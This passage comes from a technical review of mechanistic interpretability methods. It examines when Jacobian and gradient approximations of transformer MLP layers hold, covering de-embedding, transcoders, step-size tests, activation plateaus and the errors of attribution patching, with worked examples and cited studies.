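| Python dictionary value (GELU-2L) | Frozen, slightly, on the top examples |

For the dictionary latent, agreement dropped sharply on the spread-out examples.

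For the `'t` latent, the version whose gradients were more consistent across inputs agreed less with the ablations. The "it is" latent shows a similar conflict. De-embedding ranked "is" first with the normalization frozen, but produced mostly unintelligible tokens when differentiating through it. Yet only the frozen version's attributions failed. This may partly be because the model recomputes the normalization after an ablation, which a frozen gradient does not account for. A readable list of tokens is therefore poor evidence that the attributions are right. It is safer to compute both versions and run the ablation where they disagree.

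Gradient estimates also have sources of error other than normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that gradient estimates of patching effects matched real patching no better in a version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm than in the original.

### Averaged gradients and later alternatives

A gradient averaged over many inputs can represent a latent if the individual gradients point in similar directions and the inputs of interest resemble those in the average. The cosines above roughly indicate how well this works. If gradients of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of 0.70, their mean has a cosine of about 0.84 with a typical one of them. If the average pairwise cosine is 0.31, the mean's cosine with a typical gradient is below 0.6. The average gradient is therefore usable for the dictionary latent on strongly activating inputs, but not on weakly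 activating ones.

Averaging gradients does not remove errors that they all share. When the team averaged the dictionary latent's gradients over its 100 top examples, the expected quotation mark rose only from 159th place to 87th, and the top tokens were still unintelligible. The average and a single gradient shared 119 of their 200 highest-ranked tokens. The link to first-layer latents was also diffuse. Scores for 512 of them were more than two standard deviations from the mean, but a normal distribution would put several hundred that far out anyway.

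Three of the four researchers, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, soon turned to a different approach in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. In their example of the problem, patching on one prompt might show that an earlier latent for Polish surnames activates a later one, but not whether English surnames also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over prompts helps answer the general question but hides how important the connection is on any single prompt. They therefore replaced the MLP with a transcoder, whose units read the stream through fixed directions, so de-embedding no longer needs a gradient. One unit in the first layer of GPT-2 Small had "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski" among its top tokens.

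These fixed directions still produce false candidates. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turns the check that the team had done by hand for ह into a standard step. Its method selects tokens with unusually high scores, runs each through the model, and keeps only those that activate the unit. A unit that depends on context may have no reliable description in terms of single tokens.

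*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) studies an SAE that reads the residual stream directly, so it can compare the SAE's encoder directions with the token embeddings without using a gradient. This comparison can suggest which tokens activate a latent, but it does not trace the latent back through an MLP. Farnik and colleagues include the MLP and its Jacobian in their analysis, but they still have to compute the connections between latents separately for each input.

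A transcoder's general description applies to the transcoder itself, which may compute its output differently from the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders and found many units that were close copies of single MLP neurons. They also compared the transcoders' Jacobians with the MLP's in a Gemma 3 model, where the match came mostly from these copies. The other units matched poorly and varied more between training runs. For those units, a fixed direction may be easy to interpret but describe the layer's behavior near a particular input less accurately than the MLP's own gradient does.

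## Measuring how far an input can move before the approximation fails

When Dunefsky and colleagues moved an embedding gradually toward that of "VERY", the latent's activation matched the gradient's prediction at first and then diverged from it. Every local linearization of a curved function has such a limit. The most direct way to find it is to run the layer at inputs farther and farther from the starting point and compare the outputs with the predictions. This takes little compute, but whether the approximation holds depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

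### The step-size test

The test starts from an activation x recorded on a real prompt and a direction d of length 1. One Jacobian-vector product gives J d, which serves for every step length. For each step s, positive or negative, the layer runs once at x + s d, and the relative error is

‖f(x + s d) − f(x) − s J d‖ / ‖f(x + s d) − f(x)‖

The numerator is the distance between the true change and the predicted one, and the denominator is the length of the true change. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* to check the Jacobians of whole transformer layers.

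It helps to express each step as a fraction of the norm of x, because this norm varies between layers and tokens, and RMSNorm removes it before the MLP. A small step of fixed size therefore affects the MLP about twice as much when the norm of x is half as large.

In the two-neuron example, the input (1, 1) has length 1.414, the output is 0.841 and the Jacobian is (1.583, −0.5). The table shows steps along the first coordinate.

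| Step | Share of input norm | True output | Predicted output | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.7% | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.3% |
| −0.1 | 7% | 0.688 | 0.683 | 3.5% |
| −0.5 | 35% | 0.191 | 0.050 | 22% |
| −1 | 71% | −0.159 | −0.742 | 58% |
| +1 | 71% | 2.796 | 2.425 | 19% |

The last column gives the error as a share of the change in output. At a step of −0.1, the error is less than 1% of the output but 3.5% of the change, which is what a patching estimate has to get right. The test needs steps of both signs because, as the last two rows show, the error can be three times as large in one direction as in the other for the same step length.

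For small steps, doubling the step size s roughly doubles the relative error, because the curvature term grows with s² while the output change grows with s. If the relative error stops shrinking as the step shrinks, either rounding dominates or the Jacobian is wrong. A common cause of a wrong Jacobian is code that freezes the normalization when computing the Jacobian but recomputes it in the forward passes.

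The relative error can be misleading when the true change is close to zero, so the absolute error is worth recording too. Raising the second coordinate by 1 lowers the output by 0.159, while the tangent predicts a drop of 0.5. The relative error is 215%, but the absolute error of 0.341 is smaller than the 0.583 for the step of −1 in the table.

The measured error also depends on where the output is read, because the residual stream after the layer still contains the input step. Suppose the MLP's response is a fifth as long as the step, and the linear approximation of that response is off by 50%. The error is then about 10% of the change in the stream. A test of whether the MLP is locally linear should therefore use the MLP's own output.

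### Why smooth activations have no sharp boundary

For a ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of 1, the linear approximation is exact until the pre-activation falls to 0. GELU and Swish are curved almost everywhere, so even the smallest step introduces some error, which grows gradually. A ReLU layer's total error also tends to grow gradually, because its thousands of neurons have their kinks at different distances from the input.

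The distance an input can move before the linear approximation of a smooth layer fails is therefore defined only relative to an error tolerance. For negative steps along the first coordinate of the example, the error reaches 5% at a step of about 0.14 (10% of the input norm), 10% at 0.26 (18%) and 20% at 0.47 (33%). If a paper calls a layer "locally linear" without stating a tolerance, readers can't tell which of these distances applies.

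The curvature gives a quick estimate of the range. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, assume that the error of a linearized transformer block is at most (L/2)‖δ‖², where δ is the change in the input and L is a constant that limits how fast the slope changes. Since the predicted change has length |s| ‖J d‖, the relative error reaches a tolerance τ at roughly

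|s| ≈ 2τ ‖J d‖ / L

In the example, the second derivative along the first coordinate is 1.04. For a 5% tolerance, the formula gives 2 × 0.05 × 1.583 / 1.04 = 0.15, close to the 0.14 found by direct calculation. The estimate relies on the curvature staying roughly constant over the step, so it becomes unreliable at high tolerances.

### Random directions, features and differences between prompts

Even with two neurons, the error depends strongly on the direction of the step. A step of length 0.1 gives an error of 3.5% when it lowers the first coordinate and 8.7% when it raises the second. When it lowers both coordinates equally, the error is 0.9%, because the second neuron's input depends only on the difference between the coordinates, which stays the same.

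Random directions are the easiest to generate, but they tend to make a layer look more linear than it is for the changes researchers care about. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a step along a neuron's own input direction changes its pre-activation about 64 times as much as a typical random step of the same length.

A feature direction, such as the output direction of an SAE latent, is closer to what an interpretability study changes. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared steps along SAE latents' directions with a random baseline. The latents' directions changed the model's output more than the baseline for some SAEs and less for others, and directions from SAEs with fewer active latents had more effect. The experiment measured the size of the effect rather than the error of a linear approximation, but it is still a reason to doubt that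 a range found with one SAE applies to another.

The sign of the step also matters for features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) cites Jack Lindsey's finding that removing a latent affected a model's performance much more than doubling it. The two edits move the residual stream by equal amounts in opposite directions, so a linear response would have made their effects equal in size.

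The difference between two prompts' activations is the right direction to test for estimating the result of patching, because patching makes exactly that change. The step is usually large. For example, if two activations have the same norm and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the step between them is 100% of that norm. A test that stops at 10% along a random direction provides almost no information about such a patch.

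### Why a change spread over many neurons looks linear

A step of fixed length can move one neuron a long way or many neurons a little. *Some additional SAE thoughts*, a blog post on sparse autoencoders, compares the two cases using two features of length 1 in a layer of 100 GELU neurons. One feature lies along a single neuron, and the other has a component of 0.1 on each neuron.

Suppose every pre-activation starts at 0, where GELU has slope 0.5. A step of length 1 along the single-neuron feature moves that neuron's pre-activation to 1. Its activation becomes 0.841, but the tangent gives 0.5, an error of 41%. A step of the same length along the spread-out feature moves each neuron's pre-activation to 0.1. Each activation becomes 0.054 and the tangent gives 0.05, an error of 7%.

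Spreading the change across neurons doesn't remove the nonlinearity. If the step is 10 times as long, each neuron moves to 1 and the error is 41% again. With n neurons, the error follows the same curve as for a single neuron, but at steps √n times as long. The post's author once thought that an MLP could not do its nonlinear computation on widely spread features, but dropped that view after noticing that the factor is √n, not n. A model can plausibly make a feature 10 times as strong in a 100-neuron layer, provided that few other features are active at the same time. A small error at a small step therefore doesn't show that the layer handles the feature linearly at the strengths that occur in real text.

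The error also depends on whether the feature raises or lowers each neuron. The post points out that when a feature raises half of the neurons and lowers the other half, the nonlinear parts largely cancel in the output along the feature's own direction. For GELU neurons starting at 0, they cancel exactly, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z. But they cancel only in that direction. Curvature raises every neuron's activation above its tangent, whichever way the neuron moved. In the 100-neuron example, the full output still has an error of about 8%, which a measurement along only the feature's own direction would miss.

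### Measured errors in language models

Patrawala and colleagues provide one of the few direct measurements on a large model. They found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer added to the residual stream. To find which directions a layer cancels, they computed the Jacobian of the full layer, including both attention and MLP, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

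The test moved the input by αa, where a is the previous layer's contribution and α ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Across 46 randomly selected Jacobians, the relative error was consistently around 5% for |α| below 0.1. The tested values of α were 0.1 apart, so the 5% error presumably applies to α of about ±0.1.

An α of 0.1 means a step of a tenth of one layer's contribution. In most layers, this is much less than a tenth of the whole stream. If the contribution's norm were a fifth of the stream's, the step would be 2% of the stream's norm. The result supports using the Jacobian for small changes in the previous layer's contribution, but it doesn't show that the linear approximation would hold for a step of 10% of the stream's norm.

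This limits what one can conclude from the Jacobian. Patrawala and colleagues found that many of *a*'s strongest components lie along directions where the next layer's response to a small change is about −1 times that change. They interpret this as a complete reversal of those features. But undoing the previous layer's whole contribution corresponds to α = −1, twice as far as the largest step in their accuracy test.

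They did run the layer at larger steps for another purpose. The cosine between a and the next layer's output changed almost linearly with α from −1 to 1, and the cancellation generally began to weaken above α = 2. The cosine is a single number, so the rest of the output vector can still have large errors even where the cosine is nearly linear. The weakening above 2 matters for steering because researchers often add vectors several times as strong as any the model produces.

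Skifstad and colleagues measured how errors build up over many layers. The error left by one block becomes part of the input change for the next, and later blocks amplify or shrink it. They estimated L for each layer of Gemma 2 2B from observed errors, taking the largest value in their samples, and computed an upper bound on the accumulated deviation. The actual deviation stayed below the bound in every layer of 10 test runs. With adversarial prompts or a switch from Japanese text to code, linearization errors grew and the bound became looser, although the actual deviation remained stable.

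A steering controller corrected the deviation at every layer in these runs, which keeps the steps small and the tangents accurate. The runs therefore don't show how quickly errors would accumulate from multiplying 26 Jacobians together without ever comparing the result with the model. A maximum over samples can also be lower than the true maximum, as Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge.

### Similar Jacobians at different inputs

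The change in a smooth function's output from x to x + d equals the average of its Jacobians along the straight path between them, multiplied by d. The linear approximation at x is accurate if multiplying d by this average Jacobian gives nearly the same result as multiplying it by the Jacobian at x. Comparing Jacobians at different inputs therefore complements the step-size test.

Skifstad and colleagues made this comparison for 50 inputs per layer in Gemma 2 2B. For each Jacobian, they kept the few left singular vectors with the largest singular values, the output directions in which the block responds most strongly. They scored each pair of Jacobians from 0 to 1 by how well these directions matched, weighting each direction by its singular value. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts that were all about clouds,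 it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

Their controller depends on this similarity because it reuses one set of Jacobians for every prompt. But the score is incomplete evidence about tangents because it leaves out the input directions. Suppose one matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 5) and (0, 1) to zero, while another sends (0, 1) to (0, 5) and (1, 0) to zero. Both have the same strongest output direction, so comparing only that direction gives a score of 1, even though each matrix sends to zero the input that the other responds to. A Jacobian from one prompt could score 0.8 against another prompt's and still predict the wrong response to a particular feature.

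Comparing the gradients of a single latent, as in the previous section, avoids this problem because those gradients are input directions. But a high cosine similarity between the gradients at the two ends of a path doesn't show how the gradient changes along the way.

### Plateaus and stable regions

Researchers have studied how whole models behave between two prompts. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) predicted that a model's output would barely change under small changes to its real activations, forming a plateau, and would then change faster as the changes grew. They tested this in GPT-2 Small by changing the residual stream at the last token near the start of the model and measuring the effect at the end.

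The experiments used both the distance between late activations and the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so it would start out flat even if every layer were exactly linear. A plateau in the distance between activations is therefore better evidence of nonlinearity than a plateau in KL divergence.

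Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used that distance in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream activations after the first layer for two prompts, moved from one activation to the other in 50 equal steps, and ran the rest of the model at each step. In the smallest model, the output changed at a nearly constant rate between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Between "the street was very" and "the street was in", it barely changed at first, then changed sharply, then barely changed again.

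A tangent at the start of the second path would predict little change and miss most of the jump. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the typical jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while models with random weights gave almost straight lines. *Activation plateaus* therefore describes plateaus as a learned nonlinearity. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, so the Gemma results of Skifstad and colleagues may not apply to other models.

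The jumps don't coincide with individual neurons switching on or off. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between the two ends of a path, but the output typically jumped only once. Counting sign changes is therefore a poor way to find where a linear approximation of the model fails.

The starting point also has to be a real activation, meaning one the model produces when it runs on an input. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations by combining SAE latents and found that they lack the plateaus that surround real activations. A range measured around an artificial activation may therefore not apply to real ones.

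These curves include the effect of every later layer, so they don't show that any single MLP has a short range. When Janiak and colleagues made the change after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. The step-size test should cover the same part of the model as the claim it supports, which is one layer for a claim about one MLP and everything up to the logits for an estimate of a patching effect.

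### Replacing an MLP with its best-fit line

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, reports that much of the nonlinearity in MLP layers is unnecessary. Balogh fitted a matrix and an offset to the inputs and outputs of each MLP on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, replaced one MLP at a time with its fit, and measured the rise in perplexity. This tests best-fit linear approximations, so it doesn't show that tangents are accurate.

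In GPT-2 Large, replacing an MLP layer with a linear approximation raised perplexity by 0.38% to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%. Balogh suggests two reasons for the small increases. First, GELU is nearly linear over most of its input range, and the remaining deviations average out over thousands of neurons. Second, the MLP's output may be small compared with the residual stream, in which case even a very nonlinear MLP barely affects their sum.

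A linear function can fit an MLP layer or any other function very well globally even when the tangent at a given point is inaccurate. For example, z + 0.1 sin(20z) stays within 0.1 of the line y = z, and if z follows a standard normal distribution, the best-fit line explains 99.5% of the variance. But the function's slope ranges from −1 to 3. At z = 0 the tangent is three times as steep as the best-fit line, and it fails within a step of about 0.1.

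Perplexity is also an indirect measure of approximation error, because a poor replacement barely raises it if the rest of the model hardly uses the layer's output. Balogh's results are good evidence about which layers one could simplify to save computation, but they don't give a range within which a Jacobian is valid.

Balogh's results show how misleading an average over tokens can be. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement raised the prediction loss by only 0.003 on the median token but by 0.45 or more on the worst 5%. Token identity didn't predict where the loss would rise most. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity, but their average loss increases had almost no correlation (0.04) with those of the same tokens in other Wikipedia articles. If tangent errors depend on context in a similar way, a range measured on convenient prompts may not hold for the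 prompts under study.

### A rule for reporting the range

A validity range should be the largest step, as a share of the activation's norm, up to which the relative error stays below a stated tolerance, whether the step is positive or negative. It should be reported with the direction, the output measured and the set of activations tested. For the two-neuron example, a complete statement would be that at (1, 1), along the first coordinate, the relative error in the predicted change in the layer's output stays below 5% for steps of up to 10% of the input's norm.

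The range ends at the first step where the error exceeds the tolerance, even if the error falls again at larger steps, because a curve can cross its tangent by coincidence. Results over many tokens should include both the median range and the range that 95% of the tokens meet or exceed. If the intended edit is larger than the 95% figure, the linear estimate needs to be checked against a real forward pass.

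## Estimating the effect of components with one gradient

Activation patching takes one forward pass per activation, so testing every neuron in a large model is impractical. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from a single gradient. Nanda introduced it under that name in 2023, though researchers had already used similar approximations to decide which parts of a network to prune.

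### Three passes through the model

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". This is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher also chooses a metric, a single number that captures the behavior. Here it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The calculation then has four steps:

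1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
3. Backpropagate the metric through the corrupted run and store its gradient with respect to every activation.
4. For each component, multiply the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, entry by entry, and add up the products.

For a component with activation a and a metric M, the result is

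estimated effect = ∇M(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

This estimates how much the metric would rise if the corrupted run received the clean activation. To estimate the effect of patching in the other direction, one backpropagates through the clean run instead. The two estimates can differ in size because they use tangents at different points. On IOI prompts, Kramár and colleagues found that their version of the method did notably worse for patches into the corrupted run, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

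The fourth step takes almost no computation. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than directly patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The estimates add up within a layer, so the estimate for an MLP layer's output is the sum of the estimates for its neurons. They don't add up across layers, because part of an early component's effect passes through later components and would be counted twice.

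The metric must have a nonzero gradient at the starting point. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that the KL divergence from the unpatched model's output has zero gradient there because it is at its minimum before any patch. The estimated effect of every component is therefore zero.

### Gradient times activation is a patch to zero

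Some studies use no second prompt and score each component by its gradient times its activation. This is attribution patching with zero as the new value. The change in activation is 0 − a, so the estimated effect is −∇M · a. The score therefore estimates how much the metric would fall if the component's output were set to zero.

Patching an activation to zero usually changes it more than patching in the activation from a similar prompt. The distance to zero is the activation's full norm. Two activations of equal norm are closer together than that if their cosine similarity is above 0.5, which is likely when the prompts differ in one word. A component may also never output zero on real text, so the model may respond unusually to it.

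In the two-neuron example, removing an input with a score of 1.083 lowers the output by only 0.841. Differentiating through normalization can make this mismatch much worse. In a model with RMSNorm, the last residual stream vector as a whole gets a score of zero for any logit difference, even though setting the vector to zero would erase that difference.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared patches to zero with patches from other prompts in five settings. Patches to zero had a larger median error in four of them, although the gap was often small. The gap was widest for GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, at 13.2% compared with 4.9%. For Pythia-410M on the same task, patches to zero had the smaller error, at 9.4% compared with 13.3%.

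### The error from Taylor's theorem

Let δ be the change in one activation, with the rest of the input held fixed. To derive the error, we make the patch gradually and follow the metric g(t) = M(a + tδ) as t goes from 0 to 1. Its slope at t = 0 is ∇M · δ, which is the attribution patching estimate. Its second derivative is δᵀH(a + tδ)δ, where H is the Hessian of the metric. Taylor's theorem then gives the exact effect:

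M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(a + tδ)δ dt

The integral is the error. If the Hessian stayed constant along the path, the integral would equal ½ δᵀHδ, because 1 − t integrates to ½. Zhang and Wang allow the Hessian to change, but by at most a constant L₃ times the distance moved. The change adds at most L₃‖δ‖³ times the integral of (1 − t)t, which is 1/6. This gives

error = ½ δᵀHδ + R, where |R| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

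The bound on the remainder R grows with the cube of the patch's size, so R can matter more for large patches. When the quadratic term is positive and larger in magnitude than R, the true effect is higher than the estimate.

In the two-neuron example, a patch that lowers the first coordinate from 1 to 0 changes the output by −1.000. The gradient estimate is −1.583. The second derivative along this direction is 1.040, so the quadratic term is 0.520 and the remainder is 0.063. The third derivative of GELU is at most 0.779 in absolute value, so with two neurons L₃ is at most 1.56 along this path, and the bound on the remainder is 0.26.

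For a patch to the input of a plain MLP layer, we can write the quadratic term neuron by neuron if the metric is linear in the layer's output:

½ Σ_k m_k φ″(z_k) (Δz_k)²

Here m_k is the gradient of the metric with respect to neuron k's activation, and Δz_k is the change in its pre-activation. A neuron with a strongly curved activation function adds nothing if the patch doesn't move it or the metric doesn't depend on it. In a gated layer, neuron k contributes

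m_k [½ φ″(g_k) u_k (Δg_k)² + φ′(g_k) Δg_k Δu_k]

The second part comes from multiplying the two readings, so a gated layer would produce an error even if φ were a straight line.

The cubic bound is only a rough guide because nobody knows the true L₃ of a large model. Zhang and Wang estimated it for attention heads by comparing Hessian-vector products at three points on each patch's path. The resulting bound held for 82% of head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma 2 2B. It can fail because three points may miss where the Hessian changes fastest. In GPT-2 Small, most failures were in the first layer, where the estimated L₃ was highest.

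### Saturation, cancellation and overshoot

The gradient misses most of the effect when a patch moves a neuron out of saturation. Suppose a patch moves a GELU neuron's pre-activation from −3 to 2. The slope at −3 is −0.012, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.06 in the activation, but the activation rises by 1.96. The quadratic term, −0.39, is a poor guide to this error. It has the wrong sign because the curvature at −3 doesn't reflect the steep rise further along the path.

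Attention saturates too. If a head attends to two tokens and one has an attention score 7 higher than the other, that token receives a weight of 0.999. A patch that changes this difference from 7 to −1 reduces the weight by 0.73, but the gradient predicts a reduction of 0.007.

The gradient estimate of a component's total effect can have a large relative error when its effects along different paths nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 2.00 directly and lowers it by 1.80 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.20. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

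Overshoot, the opposite of saturation, occurs when the slope is steep at the start and flattens along the way, so the gradient predicts too large a change. For a GELU neuron whose input moves from 1 to −1, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 2.17, but it actually falls by 1.00.

The metric can by itself make the gradient estimate too large. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, the correct one trails by 4 logits, and a patch raises the logit difference by 8. The correct token's log-probability rises by 4.0, but the gradient estimate is 7.9. Using the logit difference as the metric avoids this error. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit difference partly because most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits, while log-probability can saturate.

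### Tests from 2023 to 2025

The first results, now mainly of historical interest, come from Nanda, who compared attribution patching with activation patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Both patches are large relative to the rest of the stream, which Nanda expected to be a problem. The first MLP layer also seems to work as an extension of the token embeddings in this model. If so, the values between its outputs for two different tokens may be meaningless, and a tangent at one output would give little information about the other. Nanda recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and activation patching to check them.

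Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues estimated the effects of edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. On a task of completing Python documentation strings, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by real patching. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that the gradient overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

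The slope is weak evidence that the estimates generally overestimate the true effects. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, which would also be the slope if the estimates and the true effects had the same spread. Random errors could therefore produce the same line without any general tendency to overestimate. Better evidence comes from a few outlying edges that Syed and colleagues patched gradually. The metric rose quickly and then flattened, so the linear estimate overshot the true effect.

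The model in this test had four attention layers and no MLP layers, so MLPs can't have caused the errors in the estimates. Despite the weak correlation, keeping the highest-scoring edges recovered known circuits better, on average over three tasks, than an established method that uses real patching. A method can therefore rank components usefully even when its estimates of effect size are unreliable.

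Kramár and colleagues carried out the first systematic study in 2024, with Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. To find the components with the largest effects, they ranked all of them by attribution patching and then checked the top ones with real patching, which removes false positives. False negatives are more serious, because a component with a low estimate never gets checked. They traced the false negatives to saturation and cancellation, and called their corrected method AtP*.

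To handle saturation in attention, AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example above, it would use the true change of 0.73 in the weight. To handle cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, setting that layer's gradient to zero each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If one layer carries the whole indirect effect in the neuron example, zeroing that layer's gradient leaves an estimate of 2.00. In a 24-layer model, the average would be about 0.11 instead of 0.02, which might be enough to get the neuron checked.

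Plain attribution patching found important components with less compute than the alternatives tested, and AtP* missed fewer of them. For attention, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. Among MLP neurons, the three worst misses that the second correction fixed had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two fit the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Cancellation tended to depend on the pair of prompts, so the correction helped less when effects were averaged over many pairs.

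The study measured ranks and compute, so it doesn't show how close the estimates were to the true effect sizes. Kramár and colleagues also proposed a correction for saturated MLP neurons when estimating edges. It approximates the pre-activation linearly, applies the activation function exactly, and uses the gradient for the remaining steps. For the neuron that moves from −3 to 2, this would give the correct change in activation of 1.96.

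Normalization was another suspected source of error in the estimate. Nanda proposed holding its scaling factor fixed during the backward pass when patching the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues analyzed the geometry of a single RMSNorm and found that fixing the factor improves the estimate when the new vector has a similar norm to the old one and points more than 60 degrees away from it. For small patches, fixing the factor usually makes the estimate worse.

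*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a more direct test. The researchers replaced the LayerNorm scaling factors in GPT-2 Small with constants, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model as they went. They then compared attribution patching with real patching of the residual stream before each block, using 480 IOI prompts. The control was a model that kept its LayerNorm and had the same amount of fine-tuning.

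Removing LayerNorm did not reduce the attribution patching error. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Removing it did make the direct path from each component to the logits exactly linear. Estimates of these direct effects with a frozen scaling factor were off by 49% on average in the original model, while the error was zero in the model without LayerNorm. Curvature elsewhere must therefore have caused most of the attribution patching error. The researchers attributed it to other nonlinearities but did not test whether these were in the attention layers or the MLPs. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the remaining layers respond, and the test covered only one task in one small model.

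### The neuron's own curvature and the response of the network

Zhang and Wang argue that the main error comes from how the whole network responds to a patch, and that the curvature of the patched component's own activation function matters little. For MLP neurons in three models, they compared φ″(z), the curvature of the neuron's activation function at its pre-activation z, with the second derivative of the metric with respect to z. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as φ″(z), and the correlation between them was 0.04. When they tried to correct the estimates using φ″(z) alone, the error rose above 750%.

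This comparison leaves out a factor. If a = φ(z) is the neuron's activation, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/da) φ″(z) + (d²M/da²) φ′(z)²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature, weighted by dM/da, which measures how strongly the metric depends on the neuron. The second is the curvature of everything downstream. Zhang and Wang compared the left side with φ″(z) alone, so multiplying the metric by 10 would make their ratio 10 times as large without changing the model. Omitting the weight can also lower the correlation, because two neurons with the same φ″(z) can have values of dM/da that differ by a factor of 50, and their own contributions to the error then differ by the same factor. The results show that φ″(z) is useless as a correction by itself, but they don't show that the first term is small.

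Their measurements of different components are a better test. The table gives the median error of attribution patching when the patches come from prompts with one token replaced at random.

| Patched component | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | – | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Neuron, after activation function | 4.3% | 6.2% | – | – |
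| Neuron, before activation function | 35.2% | 35.4% | 32.8% | – |
| MLP layer output | – | – | – | 45.6% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | – | 42.1% | – |

Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, because the rest of the network receives the same value either way, but the gradient estimates differ. The error is about 35% before the function, where the gradient has to approximate φ as well as everything downstream, and 4% to 6% after it. For single neurons, then, most of the error in pre-activation estimates comes from the neuron's own activation function, the opposite of Zhang and Wang's general claim. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to patch neurons after the activation function for this reason, and the same choice makes sense for anyone scoring individual neurons.

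The claim does hold for the other components in the table. The output of a head or an MLP layer enters the residual stream linearly, so any error must come from what happens afterward. For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated tokens in the IOI task, had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching gave 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Adding the quadratic term raised the estimate only to 0.404, so much of the error was in the remainder.

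MLPs can contribute to a large downstream error because later MLP layers are part of the network's response. A patch to an early head changes the pre-activations of neurons in every later layer, and the curvature of those neurons enters the Hessian through the sum given above. The Hessian also includes later attention layers, normalization and, for a log-probability metric, the final softmax. Large errors can arise without MLPs, as in the attention-only model, and the GPT-2 test suggests that normalization isn't the main cause in that model. Zhang and Wang report only the total, so it is unknown how much of the rest comes from MLPs. One could measure this by computing the quadratic term twice more, once with attention weights frozen and once with each MLP layer replaced by its tangent. Corrections that use the total, such as Hessian-vector products or integrated gradients, don't need this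 breakdown.

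## Finding and correcting wrong gradient estimates

Researchers who use attribution patching can deal with its errors in four steps: screen all components with the gradient, flag the doubtful estimates, correct them, and check the important components by real patching. Kramár and colleagues proposed screening followed by real patching, and Zhang and Wang added the flags and corrections.

Correcting a gradient estimate saves computation over real patching only if the correction takes less than a forward pass per component or improves many estimates at once. Some of the best-known corrections do neither when the goal is to find the effect of a single component.

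### Flagging doubtful estimates

Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the quadratic error term with the estimate itself:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

In the two-neuron example, a step of −1 along the first coordinate has an estimated effect of −1.583 and a quadratic term of 0.520, so the score is 0.33. The actual error is 0.583, or 37% of the estimate. A score near 1 means curvature could change the estimate's size or even sign. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th on the IOI task, has a score of 1.32.

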